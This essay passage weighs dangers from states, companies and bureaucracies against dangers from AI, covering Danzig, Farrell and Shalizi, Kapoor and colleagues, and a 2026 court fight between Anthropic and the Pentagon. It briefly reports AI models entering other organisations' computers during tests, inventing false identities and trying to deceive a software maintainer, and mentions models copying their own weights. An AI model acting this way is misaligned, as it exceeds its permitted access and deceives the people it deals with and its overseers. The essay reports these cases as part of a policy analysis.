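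The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a small example. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a program that scored applications for risk and treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The program had no aims and did what its owners had set it up to do. Families lost their homes, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Runciman's remedy, in the words of TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series Hosts David Runciman*, is that the checks societies apply to governments and corporations "must be made relevant" to AI.

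This version of the argument assumes that AI can't get far without a state or company. In 2026 that was still true in one sense, since AI systems needed somebody's chips and electricity. But an AI system can use an organisation's machines without its agreement. Claude models got into other organisations' computers during tests, which Anthropic did not want, and Mythos 5 invented false identities, which the UK's AI Security Institute had not asked it to do. Both organisations hosted this behaviour without supporting it.

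### Prices, forms and machines

*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) treats machine intelligence as the newest form of artificial intelligence, after markets and bureaucracies. All three reduce the world to a narrow set of inputs, such as prices, entries on a form or bits, and then look for patterns. A benefits form, for example, may ask about income and household size but have no box for the death of a grandmother who looked after the children, so the office can't take it into account.

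Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the most urgent concern is how bureaucracies and markets will use AI. He suggests supervising AI systems like junior officials, with probation, regular audits, and promotion or removal. But societies had centuries to learn to control bureaucracies, and he expects them to have much less time with machines. His view of what is most urgent depends on AI remaining mainly something that institutions use. It could still hold if AI systems had aims of their own, and supervising them like junior officials is sensible if they might have such aims.

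Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) go further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* and deny that large models are agents. On their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model has summarised. A market price similarly summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know. Such summaries are useful but always incomplete, and people can fight over what they leave out.

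Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe an example from nineteenth-century Chicago in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. Grain merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. The grades moved money from the farmers to the elevator owners even though they had no aims. A program that ranks job applicants could have a similar effect.

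This version depends most on what AI is. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could become an agent one day, but wrote in 2025 that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. By late 2026 this view was hard to maintain. Mythos 5's attempt to deceive a software maintainer, for example, makes sense only as a way of pursuing a goal. Farrell could reply that the model was pursuing a task people had set and had learned deception from human writing, but that would not have made the maintainer any safer.

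The argument still applies to the many uses of AI in which a model sorts, summarises or scores. It is also a reason to doubt that AI will give rulers perfect control. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the leaders relied on AI reports instead, officials would learn to doctor the documents the AI reads.

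Farrell and Shalizi deny that bureaucracies, markets or AI systems have intentions. Kuipers thinks companies have goals of their own. Anyone who combines Kuipers's reason for fearing companies with Farrell and Shalizi's reason for not fearing AI has to explain why a company is an agent but an AI system that plans and deceives is not.

Governments could use powerful AI systems for coercion whatever goals the systems themselves had. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, describes research by Farrell and Abraham Newman on how governments use centralised systems to coerce others, as the United States has done with SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. If hospitals and ministries around the world relied on a few American models, Washington could threaten to cut off their access.

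### Slow institutions as a brake

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give institutions a more favourable role. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will mostly determine how fast AI changes society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but testing drugs on patients takes years.

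Kapoor and his colleagues ask how to speed up the testing. They criticise both people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and people who assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They note that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share the second assumption with its chief executives. The emphasis has changed since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

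They don't claim that institutions are the real danger, but they give alignment a lower priority than many people who worry about AI do. They expect very capable models to be widely available, so making one company's model safe would leave many others that might not be. They consider alignment one defence among several, and think *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, is the most neglected.

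Their view holds only if AI's effects have to pass through slow organisations. This is true of new medicines and court judgments but much less true of attacks. Mythos 5, for example, did not need a committee's approval to write to a software maintainer. Slow organisations delay people who need their permission, so they may hold back the benefits of AI more than the harms. Resilience is a good answer to part of this problem, because a hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer from criminals, foreign governments and runaway AI.

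Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is useful evidence about those agents, but it gives little indication of how long the gap will last, so they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

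### When people have to choose

The danger from states and companies doesn't make AI less dangerous, which supports Arbital's complaint that bringing up corporations changes the subject. If states and AI each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in some period, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%. Each may also make the other more dangerous, as in an AI-enabled coup.

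A million dollars can save more lives when spent on the smaller of two dangers. Suppose one danger is expected to kill 100,000 people, and a million dollars would reduce that by 1%, saving 1,000 lives. Another is expected to kill 20,000, and the same money would reduce that by 10%, saving 2,000. Someone who thinks states are more dangerous than AI could still prefer to fund research on AI risk, if so few people work on it that each one makes a large difference.

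Farrell and colleagues say that talk of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from present problems. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. So the public can worry about both, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on rules for shutting down data centres can't spend that month on benefit fraud software.

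The choice is hardest when restraining AI means giving a state more power. To stop a dangerous training run, a government has to know where the chips are, enter the building and give orders to the people inside. A government that wanted the model for itself could use the same powers. People who mainly fear AI may accept that risk, while people who mainly fear states will want a judge to approve each order, or will oppose granting these powers at all.

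Many other measures reduce the risks both from AI systems themselves and from the states and companies that might misuse them. Better security for a model's weights makes it harder for thieves or foreign spies to steal them and for the model to copy itself. Legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing helps expose companies that hide dangerous test results and government agencies that misuse the model.

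### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the US government each argued that the other could not be trusted with control of an AI model. Anthropic let the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude, but the contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that the label normally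 goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but this label also let the department stop contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

The department based its case on Anthropic's control over Claude. One of its officials, Emil Michael, pointed out that the company could change the model's weights and safeguards. He also doubted that the software would keep working when soldiers needed it, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

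Anthropic did not want to rely on the law alone to limit what the government did with Claude. This concern has some basis. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, which it considered lawful. But a democratic argument also supports the department's position, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the army may fight.

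Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It won one and lost the other.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won on all but one claim | The department won, two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
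| Whether Anthropic was a risk | No good reason to expect sabotage | Yes, whatever its motives |

According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". Government lawyers had told her that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department couldn't evaluate them as it would hardware. They described the difficulty fairly. If the department can't predict Claude's behaviour from its weights, it has to trust the company that trained the model.

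In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. It didn't matter to the majority that Anthropic might have noble intentions, or that it had no kill switch, since the company trains each new version and the department can't use an old one forever.

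Judge Karen Henderson disagreed because the same law mentions sabotage and malicious functions, which she thought showed that Congress had meant to stop secret, hostile acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, supports her reading. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different threat. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, which defines the risk more narrowly.

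On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

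Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, companies have a reason to supply the army with models that never refuse, and refusal is one of the few protections against someone using AI to seize power. In this case, concerns about what a state might do and about what AI might make possible support the same conclusion. But Anthropic can change the safeguards it builds into Claude, so its own accountability matters too.

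### Who could overrule Anthropic

The courts have already overruled the Pentagon once, Congress can change the law, and voters can replace the president who appoints the Secretary. Outsiders would have less power over Anthropic. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public, and Fortune described the planned structure that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

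Even if every other shareholder voted together, they would lose to the founders by 50.1% to 49.9%. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but they can do so and still keep their voting majority. Their control ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

This arrangement could protect safety work from investors who want faster profits. It would also prevent those investors from correcting the founders if the founders took too much risk. The trustees could still check the founders by replacing most of the board, but the public doesn't choose the trustees.

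Formal power over a company can also fail when someone tries to use it. *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023) opens with a question about the news that OpenAI's board had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to fire him, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Anthropic's structure would make it harder for investors to overrule the board, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving. Their threat to leave will be effective for as long as the company can't replace them with AI.
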